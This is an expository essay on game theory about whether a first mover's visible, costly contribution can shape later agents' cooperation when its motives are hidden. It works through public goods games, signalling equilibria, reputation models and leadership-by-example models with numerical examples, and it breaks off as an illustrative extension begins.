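# Can a first mover's visible commitment shape later agents' choices when its motives cannot be verified?

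## What a first move can and cannot tell the agents who follow

A first mover acts before the other agents, and they can see what it does. A follower chooses after seeing or hearing of that act. First movers include the first donor to a charity appeal, a worker who sets the pace for a team, and a state that joins an environmental agreement before its neighbours. Economists often call the first mover a "leader". They use the term "leading by example" when the leader contributes in view of the others and has no power to reward or punish them.

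Followers see what the first mover does but not why. An agent that cooperates first may want the group to do well, may know that it benefits from cooperation, or may want to win trust so that it can exploit it. In game theory, a player's type is the hidden characteristic that determines what it wants. The two types that matter most here are the cooperative type and the opportunist, which cooperates only while it benefits from doing so and exploits trust when it would gain more that way. A signal is an observable act from which others draw conclusions about something hidden, such as a type. A commitment is an act, or a restriction on one's own later acts, that the agent cannot take back without a substantial loss. An announcement is a statement of intent that the agent can make or break without losing anything.

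The idea that committing first can help goes back at least to 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that a firm can gain by fixing its output before its rival does, because the rival must then adjust. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of its own options, since the other side has to plan around what is left. Both arguments rely on the first move changing the other side's best reply, which a cooperative first move does not always do.

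### A two-player contribution game

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, used a game small enough to work through by hand. A first mover L and a follower F each hold one unit. Each either keeps it (x = 0) or contributes it (x = 1), and each earns

1 − x + m(xL + xF),

where x is the player's own choice and m is the amount that every contributed unit returns to each of the two players. Let m be 0.75. A contributor then gives up 1 and gets 0.75 back, a loss of 0.25, while the other player gains 0.75. This is the smallest case of a public goods game, in which each contribution benefits the whole group but usually costs the giver more than the giver gets back.

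| | Follower contributes | Follower keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First mover contributes | 1.5 each | first mover 0.75, follower 1.75 |
| First mover keeps | first mover 1.75, follower 0.75 | 1 each |

Theorists solve such a game by backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first. Suppose the follower cares only about its own payoff and the first mover knows this. If the first mover contributes, the follower earns 1.5 by contributing too and 1.75 by keeping its unit. If the first mover keeps its unit, the follower earns 0.75 by contributing and 1 by keeping. The follower therefore keeps its unit in both cases. The first mover can foresee this, so it expects 0.75 from contributing and 1 from keeping, and it keeps its unit too. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 1.5, the same result as if the follower could not see the first move. A visible, costly and irreversible contribution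 would not change the follower's choice, whether it was made out of goodwill or calculation.

Many people, unlike this follower, are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate if they see or expect others to cooperate. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications of one public goods experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave regardless of what others did. *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001) studied games with the same structure as the one above and found that the first mover's choice mattered more for cooperation than any other variable it examined.

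Let k be the share of conditional cooperators among the followers that a first mover might meet, and let the rest be selfish. A first mover that keeps its unit earns 1, because both kinds of follower then keep theirs. If it contributes, it earns 1.5 with probability k and 0.75 otherwise, which averages 0.75 + 0.75k. Contributing is at least as good as keeping when

0.75 + 0.75k ≥ 1, that is, when k ≥ 1/3.

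For other values of m between 0.5 and 1, the threshold is (1 − m)/m, so one conditional cooperator in nine followers is enough at m = 0.9, but two in three are needed at m = 0.6. Followers who would contribute anyway don't count toward the threshold, because the first move doesn't change what they do. Potters and colleagues likewise state the condition as a difference. When m is 0.75, a contribution must raise the follower's chance of contributing by at least 33.3 percentage points. When both players in their experiment knew that m was 0.75, followers contributed in 33.3% of cases after the first mover contributed and never after it kept its unit. A first mover interested only in its average earnings therefore had nothing to gain or lose by contributing.

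The share k also varies with the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the general form of the game above, with eight different sets of payoffs. Conditional cooperation ranged from 27% to 48% across the games, and more than 70% of participants changed their strategy as follower at least once. Followers reciprocated more often when free riding would have gained them little or cost the first mover a lot.

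The share of conditional cooperators that a first mover needed to break even varied even more. Each player always earned 500 points from mutual cooperation. Where mutual defection earned each player 200, the payoffs imply a threshold of 27% or 38%, depending on the game, and between 28% and 44% of followers were conditional cooperators. Where it earned them 400, the threshold was 69% or 78%, and the observed share was always below half. These calculations leave out the few followers who cooperated whatever the first mover did. Whether a first mover gains by cooperating can therefore depend on the game's payoffs, even when the followers are the same people.

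With more players, the incentive to contribute also depends on an agent's position and the size of the group. In *Imitation and the Incentive to Contribute Early in a Sequential Public Good Game*, Cartwright and Patel (2010) showed that an agent early enough in the sequence wants to contribute if it thinks imitation is likely enough, and that a larger group weakens this incentive.

Once k passes the threshold, even a first mover that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to contribute, and the follower cannot distinguish its contribution from a generous one. So the more reliably followers respond to contributions, the less a contribution reveals about the first mover's motive. Below the threshold, a contribution is better evidence of motive because profit within the game cannot explain it. But to interpret it this way, the follower would need to know what the first mover believed about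 k, and it usually does not.

### Four ways a first move can change later choices

A first move can change the follower's own payoffs. It can also give the follower information about the value of cooperating, the first mover's type, or what other followers will do. Several of these effects can produce the same behaviour. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund point out in *Seeds to Succeed* that when donors give more after a large first gift, the gift may have brought the project within reach or persuaded them that the charity is good.

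In the running game, the first move can't influence the follower through payoffs, because contributing costs the follower 0.25 whatever the first mover has done. It can when the return on a contribution depends on the total. Bracha and colleagues studied a project that returns nothing until contributions reach 6 units, after which every unit returns 50 cents to each of two players. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each and the next four cost 70 cents each. Covering all 6 alone costs $3.30 and returns $3.00, so nobody does it, and two players who choose without seeing each other's contributions can get stuck at zero. If the first mover contributes one unit, the follower can complete the project with 5 more. This costs the follower $2.60 and returns $3.00, so a selfish follower will do it.

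Despite this prediction, when people played the game, a threshold of this size was too low for the order of moves to help, because players who were unsure what the other would do gave more to make sure they reached it. With a higher threshold, groups often failed when they gave simultaneously, and a visible first gift made success much more likely.

The payoff channel can also work against cooperation. Bracha and colleagues cite an analysis by Hal Varian in which one donor's money is a perfect substitute for another's. The first donor can then give little and leave the rest to later donors, and the total is no larger than if everyone had given at once. *Effective Leadership Selection in Complementary Teams* (Hattori and Yamada, 2019) reaches the opposite result for teams with synergy, where members produce more together than they would separately. In its model, the follower's best effort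 is proportional to 1 + αg, where g is the first mover's effort and α is the strength of the synergy. When α is positive, harder work by the first mover gives even a selfish follower a reason to work harder.

The information channels change the follower's beliefs about the payoffs, not the payoffs themselves. If the first mover knows m and the follower does not, a contribution is evidence that contributing is worthwhile, and a purely selfish follower may act on it. A contribution can also be evidence of the first mover's type, and therefore of how it will behave later.

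When there are at least two followers, their beliefs about each other can matter. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, put students in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. In half of the groups, one randomly chosen member contributed first, and the others then estimated what their fellow followers would give and were paid for accuracy. The first mover's contribution strongly shaped those estimates, especially in the first round. Members with a given belief about others' contributions gave the same amount whether or not their group had a first mover, as one would expect if the example worked by changing beliefs. In later rounds, followers put more weight on what other followers had done before than on the first mover's current contribution,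 so a first mover who started with a low contribution could do little to undo its effect.

### When the motive matters

Suppose the first mover has paid its unit into the common account and cannot withdraw it. A follower can ignore the reason for the payment if it cares only about payoffs, knows what the account returns and will never deal with the first mover again. It earns 1.5 or 1.75 in the running game whether the first mover is a philanthropist or a cheat. Such a follower can also ignore the motive behind the seed gift of one unit. The gift is plainly self-serving, since the first mover gains $2.60 and leaves the follower 40 cents, but the follower still does better by completing the project than by refusing.

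Some conditional cooperators can also ignore the first mover's motive. Potters and colleagues consider a follower that dislikes being ahead, so it values an outcome at its own payoff minus β times the amount by which it out-earns the other player. If it free rides on a contribution, it earns 1.75 and is ahead by 1, so it values that outcome at 1.75 − β. If it matches the contribution, both players earn 1.5. It therefore matches whenever β is at least 0.25, regardless of why the first mover contributed.

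The first mover's motive begins to matter when the follower's payoff will depend on what the first mover does later. Suppose the two players meet for one more round with the roles reversed, so that the former follower goes first. A cooperative partner will match a contribution, while an opportunist, with no further rounds to consider, will keep its unit. Contributing then earns the former follower 1.5 if its partner is cooperative and 0.75 if its partner is an opportunist, while keeping earns 1. As before, it should contribute only if it thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is at least one-third. An incomplete first move creates the same kind of dependence. If the first mover has paid one instalment and announced the rest, a follower that relies on the remainder has to judge whether the first mover will pay it.

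Motive also matters when the follower treats the first mover's act as information. At m = 0.75, a contribution by the follower gives the first mover 0.75 and leaves the follower 0.25 worse off, so the first mover would want the follower to contribute even though a selfish follower would regret it. A follower that does not know m has to judge whether the first mover contributed because each agent gains by contributing or because it wanted to be copied.

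Finally, some followers reward good intentions. Potters and colleagues distinguish a follower that dislikes unequal earnings from one that sees a contribution as kind and wants to repay it. Both may match a contribution, and an observer of a single round could not tell them apart. But if each suspects that the contribution was made to induce its own, only the second has less reason to match it, because a calculated favour is less kind.

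### Beliefs and equilibria

Theorists use Bayesian updating to work out what a follower should conclude from a first move. The follower starts with a probability for each type of first mover and revises it according to how likely each type was to make that move. Suppose that 25 of 100 possible first movers are cooperative and 75 are opportunists, and that every cooperative one contributes. If no opportunist contributes, a contributor is certainly cooperative. If each opportunist contributes with probability 1/2, an average of 37.5 opportunists contribute alongside the 25 cooperative first movers, so a given contributor has a 40% chance of being cooperative. If every opportunist contributes, the chance is 25%, the same as before the move. In general, when a share p of first movers is cooperative and opportunists imitate them with probability q, the revised probability that a contributor is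 cooperative is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The follower's conclusion thus depends on what opportunists do, which depends in turn on how followers will respond. An equilibrium determines both together. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also includes beliefs. At every point in the game, each player does the best it can given its beliefs, which follow from the strategies by Bayesian updating wherever updating is possible. Updating is impossible after an act that no type chooses in the equilibrium, so the theorist must assume what followers would think on seeing it. Different assumptions can support different equilibria of the same game.

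In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so the act reveals the type. This is stable only if an opportunist would lose at least as much by imitating the act as it would gain from the resulting trust. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the act reveals nothing about type. The follower in the example still has its 25%, which is below the one-third it needs, so it keeps its unit when the roles reverse.

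In a partly pooling equilibrium, opportunists imitate cooperative types some of the time, so contributing is weak evidence of being cooperative. Suppose opportunists gain more from being trusted than they lose by contributing. If followers trusted every contributor, all opportunists would contribute, and contributing would no longer be evidence of type. If followers trusted none, opportunists would have no reason to contribute, so anyone who did would be cooperative. An equilibrium can lie between these extremes, with two-thirds of opportunists contributing. Then 25 of every 75 contributors are cooperative, exactly one-third, which leaves the follower indifferent between trusting a contributor and not.

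## Theory: inferring the first mover's motive from a costly act

How much a follower can infer about the first mover's motive depends on what each type of first mover gives up by making the move and what it would gain from the follower's trust. A small signalling game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how these two factors interact.

The first mover is either cooperative or an opportunist, and only it knows which. It chooses whether to perform a visible act that lowers its own payoff. The follower sees the choice and then decides whether to trust the first mover, for example by lending it money. The follower gains 2 if it trusts a cooperative first mover, loses 4 if it trusts an opportunist, and gets 0 if it withholds trust. If the follower thinks the first mover is cooperative with probability b, trusting earns it 2b − 4(1 − b) on average, so it trusts when b is at least 2/3.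 Its initial estimate of b is 1/2. The follower's trust is worth 3 to a cooperative first mover and 5 to an opportunist, which gains more because it exploits the follower.

If the follower could observe nothing, it would lose 1 on average by trusting, so it would withhold trust and everyone would get 0. If it could verify the motive, it would trust only cooperative first movers, who would get 3 without needing to signal.

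A follower who cannot verify the first mover's motive may be able to infer it from the costly act. The table shows what each type of first mover would gain by performing the act if the follower then trusted that mover.

| Cost to cooperative type | Cost to opportunist | Net gain to cooperative type | Net gain to opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
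| 2 | 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

### Equal and unequal costs

An act that costs both types 2 cannot earn trust in equilibrium. The opportunist gains more from being trusted, so any act that is worthwhile for a cooperative first mover is even more worthwhile for an opportunist. If any cooperative first movers perform the act, all the opportunists do too, and at most half of those who act are cooperative. The follower trusts only if the chance that the first mover is cooperative is at least two-thirds, so it withholds trust, and neither type has a reason to act. Raising the cost does not help. At a cost of 4 to both types, only opportunists would be willing to act in order to gain trust. At a cost of zero, the act becomes an announcement, which both types would make.

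If acting costs a cooperative first mover 2 and an opportunist 6, the follower can tell them apart by whether they act. Suppose the follower trusts only those who act. A cooperative first mover then gains 1 by acting and an opportunist would lose 1, so only cooperative first movers act and the follower is right to trust them. The act might be opening the first mover's accounts, for example, which would take an honest firm some staff time but deprive a dishonest one of its hidden profits. The follower does as well as it would if it could verify motives, but the cooperative first mover gets 1 instead of 3 because acting costs it 2.

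In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this logic for employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second y/2, and education adds nothing to productivity. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers choose no education if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive ones choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is above 1, so the groups separate for any y* between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, it could not convey useful information in equilibrium.

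Separation can also leave all the workers worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, employers pay everyone 1.5. In each of Spence's separating equilibria, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

If acting costs the cooperative type 2 and an opportunist 4, an opportunist who acts and is trusted gains 5 − 4 = 1, so the types cannot separate fully. In a partly pooling equilibrium, all cooperative first movers act and half of the opportunists imitate them. Of every 100 first movers, 50 cooperative ones and 25 opportunists act, so someone who acts is cooperative with probability 2/3. At that probability, the follower is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. The follower trusts 80% of those who act, which makes opportunists indifferent between acting and not acting, because their expected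 benefit of 0.8 × 5 equals their cost of 4.

A cooperative first mover then gets 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4. The follower trusts 40 cooperative first movers and 20 opportunists out of the original 100, so it gains 80 from the first group and loses 80 to the second. The act has made trust possible, but the follower's average gain from trusting is zero.

The outcome also depends on the follower's initial estimate. If it is 0.7 and the costs are still 2 and 4, there is a pooling equilibrium in which every first mover acts. The estimate is high enough for the follower to trust them all, and each type gains 1. Both types act because the follower would distrust anyone who did not. The cost is wasted, since the follower could have trusted everyone without it. Spence found the same pattern in the job market, where a qualification can remain a stable requirement even though every applicant has it and employers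 learn nothing from it.

### Cost relative to the value of trust

In Spence's example, the higher wage is worth the same to both groups, so the signal only has to cost the more productive group less. Signaling is harder for a cooperative first mover because an opportunist gains more from trust. Each type will act only if it has a high enough chance of earning trust to justify the cost. A cooperative first mover with a cost of 2 needs a chance of at least 2/3. An opportunist needs a chance of at least 2/5 if its cost is 2 and 4/5 if its cost is 4. If its cost is 6, it won't act even if trust is certain.

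When the follower starts out unwilling to trust, the act can earn trust only if the cooperative type would act at a lower chance of success than the opportunist. Costs of 2 for the cooperative type and 3 for the opportunist fail this test, because the opportunist would act at a 3/5 chance of success and the cooperative type only at 2/3. With these values of trust, the opportunist's cost must be more than five-thirds of the cooperative type's. In general, the act's cost relative to the gain from trust must be lower for the cooperative type, and an act that does not meet this condition is not evidence of good intentions, however costly it is.

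Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, derived a similar condition for states that distrust each other. Trustworthy states can reassure one another in equilibrium if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The risk matters because the other side may not respond to a concession. Suppose that a quarter of followers refuse to trust anyone, whatever they see, and that the first mover cannot tell which ones. If acting costs a cooperative first mover 2 and an opportunist 4, the cooperative one still gains 0.75 × 3 − 2 = 0.25 by acting, while the opportunist would lose 0.25. The act now separates the two types, which it did not do when every follower was open to persuasion.

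Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for cuts in return. American leaders would gain from cooperating if he had really changed Soviet aims, and lose if he was planning to exploit them. The costly act was the withdrawal rather than the speech. A government that planned to threaten Western Europe would have given up more by withdrawing the divisions, because it would have needed them. The episode fits the theory, but a single case cannot show how much of the change in American beliefs came from the troop cuts.

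Scholars of international relations disagree about how often a suitable act exists. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, while others reply that a benign state should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

In the illustrative game, whether the act can reveal the first mover's motive depends on the ratio of the two costs and on whether the first mover can adjust the size of the act. If the costs are 2 and 4, making the act a quarter larger would raise them to 2.5 and 5. The opportunist would then gain nothing by imitating, and the cooperative type would keep 0.5, slightly more than before. If the costs are equal, changing the size of the act does not help.

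A costly act of the right size may also be unavailable. Spence considered a case in which workers could choose only one or three units of education. One unit would not distinguish the more productive workers, and three would cost them more than they would gain in wages.

### A check that catches some opportunists

A follower that cannot verify motives reliably may still be able to run an imperfect check, such as an audit. Suppose it checks every first mover that acts and refuses to trust any that the check flags. The check flags an opportunist with probability v and never flags a cooperative type. At costs of 2 and 4, an opportunist that imitates now has an expected payoff of 5(1 − v) − 4. This is zero or less when v is at least 0.2, so the types can separate again.

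A check that catches only one opportunist in five is therefore enough, because the cost of the act already removes most of what an opportunist could gain. Without the act, the check would have to catch at least half of them. The follower would put the probability that a first mover who passed was cooperative at 1/(2 − v), which reaches the required 2/3 only when v is 0.5.

A weaker check, with v = 0.1, raises the share of opportunists that imitate from 50% to about 56%, because the follower now trusts 89% of those who pass instead of 80%. But it also raises the average gain of cooperative first movers from 0.4 to 0.67. With a further penalty of 5 for exposure, catching one in ten opportunists would be enough for separation.

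These results depend on the check never making a false accusation. If only cooperative types acted and the check sometimes accused one of them, every accusation would be false. The follower would do best to ignore accusations, and opportunists could then act without fearing them. So if the check can make false accusations, an accusation is informative only if some opportunists still imitate the cooperative types.

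### When followers ignore the signal

Even at costs of 2 and 6, which allow the types to separate, there is another equilibrium in which nobody acts because the follower would take anyone who acted for an opportunist. Acting would have a cost and no benefit, so neither type does it, and the follower never sees evidence against its belief. The same can happen to Spence's employers. If they do not expect education to be worth rewarding at the levels workers can afford, nobody acquires it, and the employers never find out how productive educated workers would have been.

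The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, is the best-known way to rule out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs of this kind. When the follower sees an act that nobody was supposed to perform, it should ask which types could have gained from it under the most favourable response. At a cost of 6, an opportunist would get −1 even if the act earned trust, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A cooperative first mover could gain 1. The follower should therefore conclude that the first mover is cooperative and trust it. Cooperative first movers who expect this response will act, so the equilibrium in which nobody acts fails the criterion.

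At costs of 2 and 4, the criterion doesn't rule out a follower that suspects whoever performs the act, because an opportunist could also gain 1 if the act earned trust. Cooperative first movers can't win over such a follower by performing the act, even though the same game has an equilibrium in which the act earns trust 80% of the time. The criterion also assumes that the follower knows roughly what the act would cost an opportunist and what trust would be worth to the opportunist. A follower that has never dealt with this kind of first mover may not know either.

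### Sunk costs and tied hands

A first mover can pay for its signal immediately, or it can risk a penalty for breaking its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called these sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it mobilises troops, because it pays for the mobilisation whatever happens next. A leader ties hands by making a threat or commitment that a domestic audience will punish them for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

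Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which earlier work had often confused. In the illustrative game, an opportunist that has sunk a cost of 4 still gains 5 by exploiting the follower, so the payment is useful only for what it reveals about type. If the first mover instead faces a penalty only for exploiting the follower, a cooperative type never has to pay it. When that penalty is more than 5, no first mover gains by exploiting the follower, so the follower can rely on all first movers that have accepted it, without having to identify any opportunists among them.

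A penalty smaller than the opportunist's gain can be worse than a sunk cost of the same size. Opportunists who face a penalty of 4 pay it only after gaining 5, so they lose nothing by accepting it in advance. They all accept, which leaves the follower at its initial estimate of 1/2, whereas a sunk cost of 4 kept half of them out. If an opportunist expects to escape the penalty half of the time, the penalty must be more than 10 to deter it, because the expected penalty has to exceed the gain of 5.

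Many acts are costly and also change what the first mover will want to do later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever the outcome, but that mobilising also raises its chance of winning if war comes. His model includes both effects, and it allows bluffing in equilibrium. So the absence of bluffing in Fearon's models does not carry over to every such act.

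### Rewards, publicity and mixed motives

The first movers in the illustrative game are of two clear types. Actual first movers may care somewhat about the cause, somewhat about money and somewhat about what others think of them, and a follower sees only the combined result. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled this mixture. A person contributes an amount a, at a personal cost of ka²/2, and receives a reward of y for each unit. In a simple version of the model, concern for the cause and concern for money vary independently across people, and everyone has the same wish to look altruistic. Each person then contributes

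a = (A + yM)/k + wρ(y), where ρ(y) = 1/(1 + y²σM²/σA²).

Here A is how much the person values contributing, M is how much they value money, and w is how much they want to look altruistic. σA² and σM² are the variances of A and M in the population. The weight ρ(y) is the share of any unexpected generosity that observers attribute to altruism rather than to the reward.

Without a reward, ρ is 1 and observers attribute all of it to altruism. If the standard deviation of M is half that of A, ρ falls to 1/2 at a reward of 2 and to 1/5 at a reward of 4. Giving then improves the contributor's reputation less, so a reward can reduce contributions. With k = 1, w = 10, and averages of 4 for A and 1 for M, the average contribution falls from 14 without a reward to 11 at a reward of 2 and 10 at a reward of 4. It returns to 14 only when the reward is close to 10.

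Bénabou and Tirole support this prediction with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men were willing to join. A payment of about $7 reduced the women's rate to 30%. The men's rate rose to 37%, but this change was not statistically significant. When participants could pass the payment to a charity, the women's rate rose to 53%. The model explains the difference between women and men if women care more about appearing compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assume but the experiment did not measure.

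Followers also have less reason to attribute a good deed to goodwill when the first mover receives a subsidy, a tax advantage or new customers for it, even if goodwill was the main motive.

Publicity has a similar effect when people differ in how much they care about their image. The more visible an act is, the more observers suspect that the person did it for show. Bénabou and Tirole found that when visibility is already high, ρ, the weight observers put on altruism, falls in proportion to visibility raised to the power −2/3, while the total reputational incentive grows only with its cube root. Making the act eight times as visible therefore doubles the reputational incentive but cuts ρ to a quarter. Anonymous donations avoid this suspicion and are widely considered the most admirable, but they are typically less than 1% of the total. A first mover that wants others to follow cannot avoid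 suspicion this way, because they have to see what it did.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, studied the problem more generally. Agents in their model differ in their natural action, what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, how easily they can exceed that action. As the stakes rise, the act reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the act to more observers can, by raising the stakes, leave the existing observers less well informed.

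In a second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), they wrote the observed act as

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m measures how easy the act is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the observer responds to the act. If η and γ vary independently with equal variances and m is 1, the natural action explains a share 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in what the observer sees. The share is 1 when the observer ignores the act and 1/2 when β is 1. This has the same form as Bénabou and Tirole's ρ(y), with the strength of the observer's response in place of the reward.

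A follower can therefore learn more by committing to respond less. With these values, a follower that keeps adjusting its response to fit the evidence ends up with a β of about 0.68, while Frankel and Kartik show that the best β to commit to is about 0.59. Their formula implies that this commitment reduces the follower's average squared error by about 9%, because first movers exaggerate less when they have less to gain. The follower has to keep to 0.59 even though the acts it then sees are informative enough to justify a response of 0.74.

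It is difficult for many followers acting separately to limit how strongly they respond to a first mover's signal. A bank that gives too little weight to borrowers' credit records loses business to banks that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect followers in a competitive market to end up responding more strongly. First movers then have more incentive to exaggerate, and each follower learns less than it would if all of them held back.

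## Theory: learning from the first mover whether cooperation pays

A first mover may know more than the followers about whether cooperation is worthwhile. A worker who has seen the order book knows whether extra effort is worthwhile, and a donor who has inspected a charity knows whether it does any good. Followers can learn from what the first mover does, but they have to take into account that the first mover wants them to copy it.

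### Working first

*Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) asks how a leader who has an incentive to mislead rational followers can still get them to follow voluntarily. In the model, one member of a team knows the return to effort and the others do not. *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy* (Zhou, 2012) works through a simple case with three workers. Each chooses an effort x, which costs that worker x²/2. The team produces θ times the sum of the three efforts, where θ is the return to effort, and each worker receives a third of the output.

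If everyone knows θ, another unit of effort earns a worker θ/3 and costs x, so each worker stops at x = θ/3. The team would do best if everyone worked θ, but each worker ignores the two-thirds of the output that goes to the others.

Now suppose that only one worker knows θ and simply tells the others that it is high. She receives θ/3 for every unit of effort they add, so she wants them to believe θ is high whatever its true value. If the others understand this, they ignore her announcement.

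If she works first and the followers can see how hard, there is a separating equilibrium in which she works 2θ/3 and her effort reveals θ. The followers infer that θ is 1.5 times her effort, and each works θ/3, half as much as she did. Another unit of effort from her therefore brings half a unit from each follower and raises total effort by two units. Her share of the extra output is 2θ/3, so she stops when her effort reaches 2θ/3, as the followers assumed she would.

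Let θ be 3. If everyone knows this, each works 1 unit and earns 2.5, for a total of 7.5. If only the first mover knows, she works 2 units and the others still work 1. She earns 2 and they earn 3.5 each, so the total rises to 9. The team gains only because the first mover works twice as hard. She would prefer everyone to know θ, but she would not gain by working less. If she worked 1 unit, the others would conclude that θ was 1.5 and work half a unit each, which would leave her with 1.5. She would not gain by exaggerating θ either. To convince them that it was 4.5, she would have to work 3 units, and she would again earn 1.5.

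A given effort is the same burden to the first mover whatever θ is, but the work it prompts from the followers is worth more to her when θ is high. Her effort is therefore credible for the same reason as education in Spence's job market. The followers know that she wants them to work, but they can infer θ correctly even if she isn't generous, because they also know what she earns from the team's output and how much of a burden her effort is to her.

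Zhou also asked whose effort each worker should see. Suppose the three workers act in turn and each sees only the effort of the one directly before. The second worker now has someone to persuade, so he works about 0.54θ instead of 0.33θ. The first mover therefore gains more from setting an example, and she works about 0.73θ. The total payoff at θ = 3 rises from 9 to about 10.2. The last worker must not see the first one's effort, because he would then learn θ from it and the second worker would have no reason to work harder. Zhou concludes that a charity should approach donors one after another without showing them the whole history of gifts.

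### Giving first after checking the charity

*The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund 2002) models a first donor who must decide whether to pay for the information that Hermalin's first mover simply has. Two donors have the same income, say 100 each. A charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. If it is good, each donor's wellbeing is √x + √G, where x is what that donor keeps and G is the total given. The first donor can pay to find out which kind of charity it is, but the second donor cannot see whether she did. The charity decides whether to publicise her gift before the second donor gives.

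If both donors knew that the charity was good, each would give 33.3 and it would receive 66.7. If neither knew, each would give 11.1. If charities of both kinds publicise the first gift and checking costs less than about 19, the first donor checks, then gives nothing to a worthless charity and about 43 to a good one. The second donor infers from the 43 that the charity is good and adds about 28.5. The total is about 71.5, more than the 66.7 the charity would receive if both donors knew its quality from the start.

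The first donor gives 43 instead of 33.3 because a donor who had not paid for the information would also be willing to give 33.3, but not 43. Such a donor would give 33.3 to get the second donor to give more, in case the charity was good. The second donor responds to the larger gift by giving less than 33.3, but this offsets only half of the increase.

If checking costs less than about 5, there is another equilibrium in which good charities do not publicise gifts. The first donor checks and gives, the second leaves the giving to her, and a good charity receives just under 50. Vesterlund considers this equilibrium less plausible because a good charity receives more when it publicises. Her result also assumes that charities report the first gift truthfully, which she thinks reasonable because others can verify the amount.

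Informed donors can end up giving first even when a model does not assume that order. *After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005) lets donors determine the order themselves. In equilibrium, informed and uninformed donors can give at the same time, or the informed can give first.

### Three possible returns

The two-player contribution game that Potters and colleagues used can show how hidden information affects cooperation. Each player again holds one unit, and every contributed unit returns m to each player. Both players care only about their own payoffs. This time m is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and the first mover knows its value while the follower knows only the three possibilities.

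A player who knows m and cannot influence the other player contributes only if m is greater than 1, so if both know m, they contribute only when m is 1.5. If the follower knows neither m nor what the first mover did, it expects to get back 0.75 units for contributing 1, so it keeps its unit.

Suppose instead that the follower sees the first move and copies it. The first mover then gets 1 by keeping its unit, whatever the value of m. If it contributes, the follower does too, and the first mover gets 2m, which is 0, 1.5 or 3 when m is 0, 0.75 or 1.5. It therefore contributes when m is 0.75 or 1.5 and keeps its unit when m is 0. A follower who sees a contribution knows that m is equally likely to be 0.75 or 1.5, so its expected return from contributing is (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125. This is more than the 1 it would get by keeping its unit, so it contributes too. If the first mover keeps its unit,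 the follower knows that m is 0 and keeps its own.

| What players know | m = 0 | m = 0.75 | m = 1.5 | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know m | neither contributes | neither contributes | both contribute | 1.67 |
| Only the first mover knows m, and its move is hidden | neither contributes | neither contributes | only the first mover contributes | 1.33 |
| Only the first mover knows m, and its move is visible | neither contributes | both contribute | both contribute | 1.83 |

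No other equilibrium exists. The first mover never contributes when m is 0 and always contributes when m is 1.5, so the expected return after a contribution is at least 1.125, even if the first mover also contributes every time m is 0.75.

The players cooperate more when the follower doesn't know m than when it does, because the follower cannot tell whether m is 0.75 or 1.5. If it knew that m was 0.75, both players would keep their units and each would get 1 instead of 1.5. Contributing when m is 0.75 is mildly misleading, since the first mover does it to be copied, but the follower still ends up better off than it would with full information.

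In Hermalin's model, by contrast, the first mover's effort can take any value and reveals θ exactly, so followers never do more than they would if they knew θ. In this game the first mover can only contribute or not. Contributing does not reveal m exactly, so the follower contributes even when m is 0.75. When Potters and colleagues ran the game in the laboratory, making the first move visible raised contributions only when followers did not know m.

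### A first mover with an outside reward

In all of these models, followers know what the first mover stands to gain. A real first mover may also contribute for a reason followers cannot check, such as publicity. None of the papers above includes such a first mover, so the following extension of the three-state game is an illustration, not a published result.

Let q be the probability that an outside reward leads the first mover to contribute regardless of the value of m. The follower knows q but cannot tell whether a particular first mover has such a reward. With probability 1 − q, the first mover is ordinary and has the same payoffs as before.

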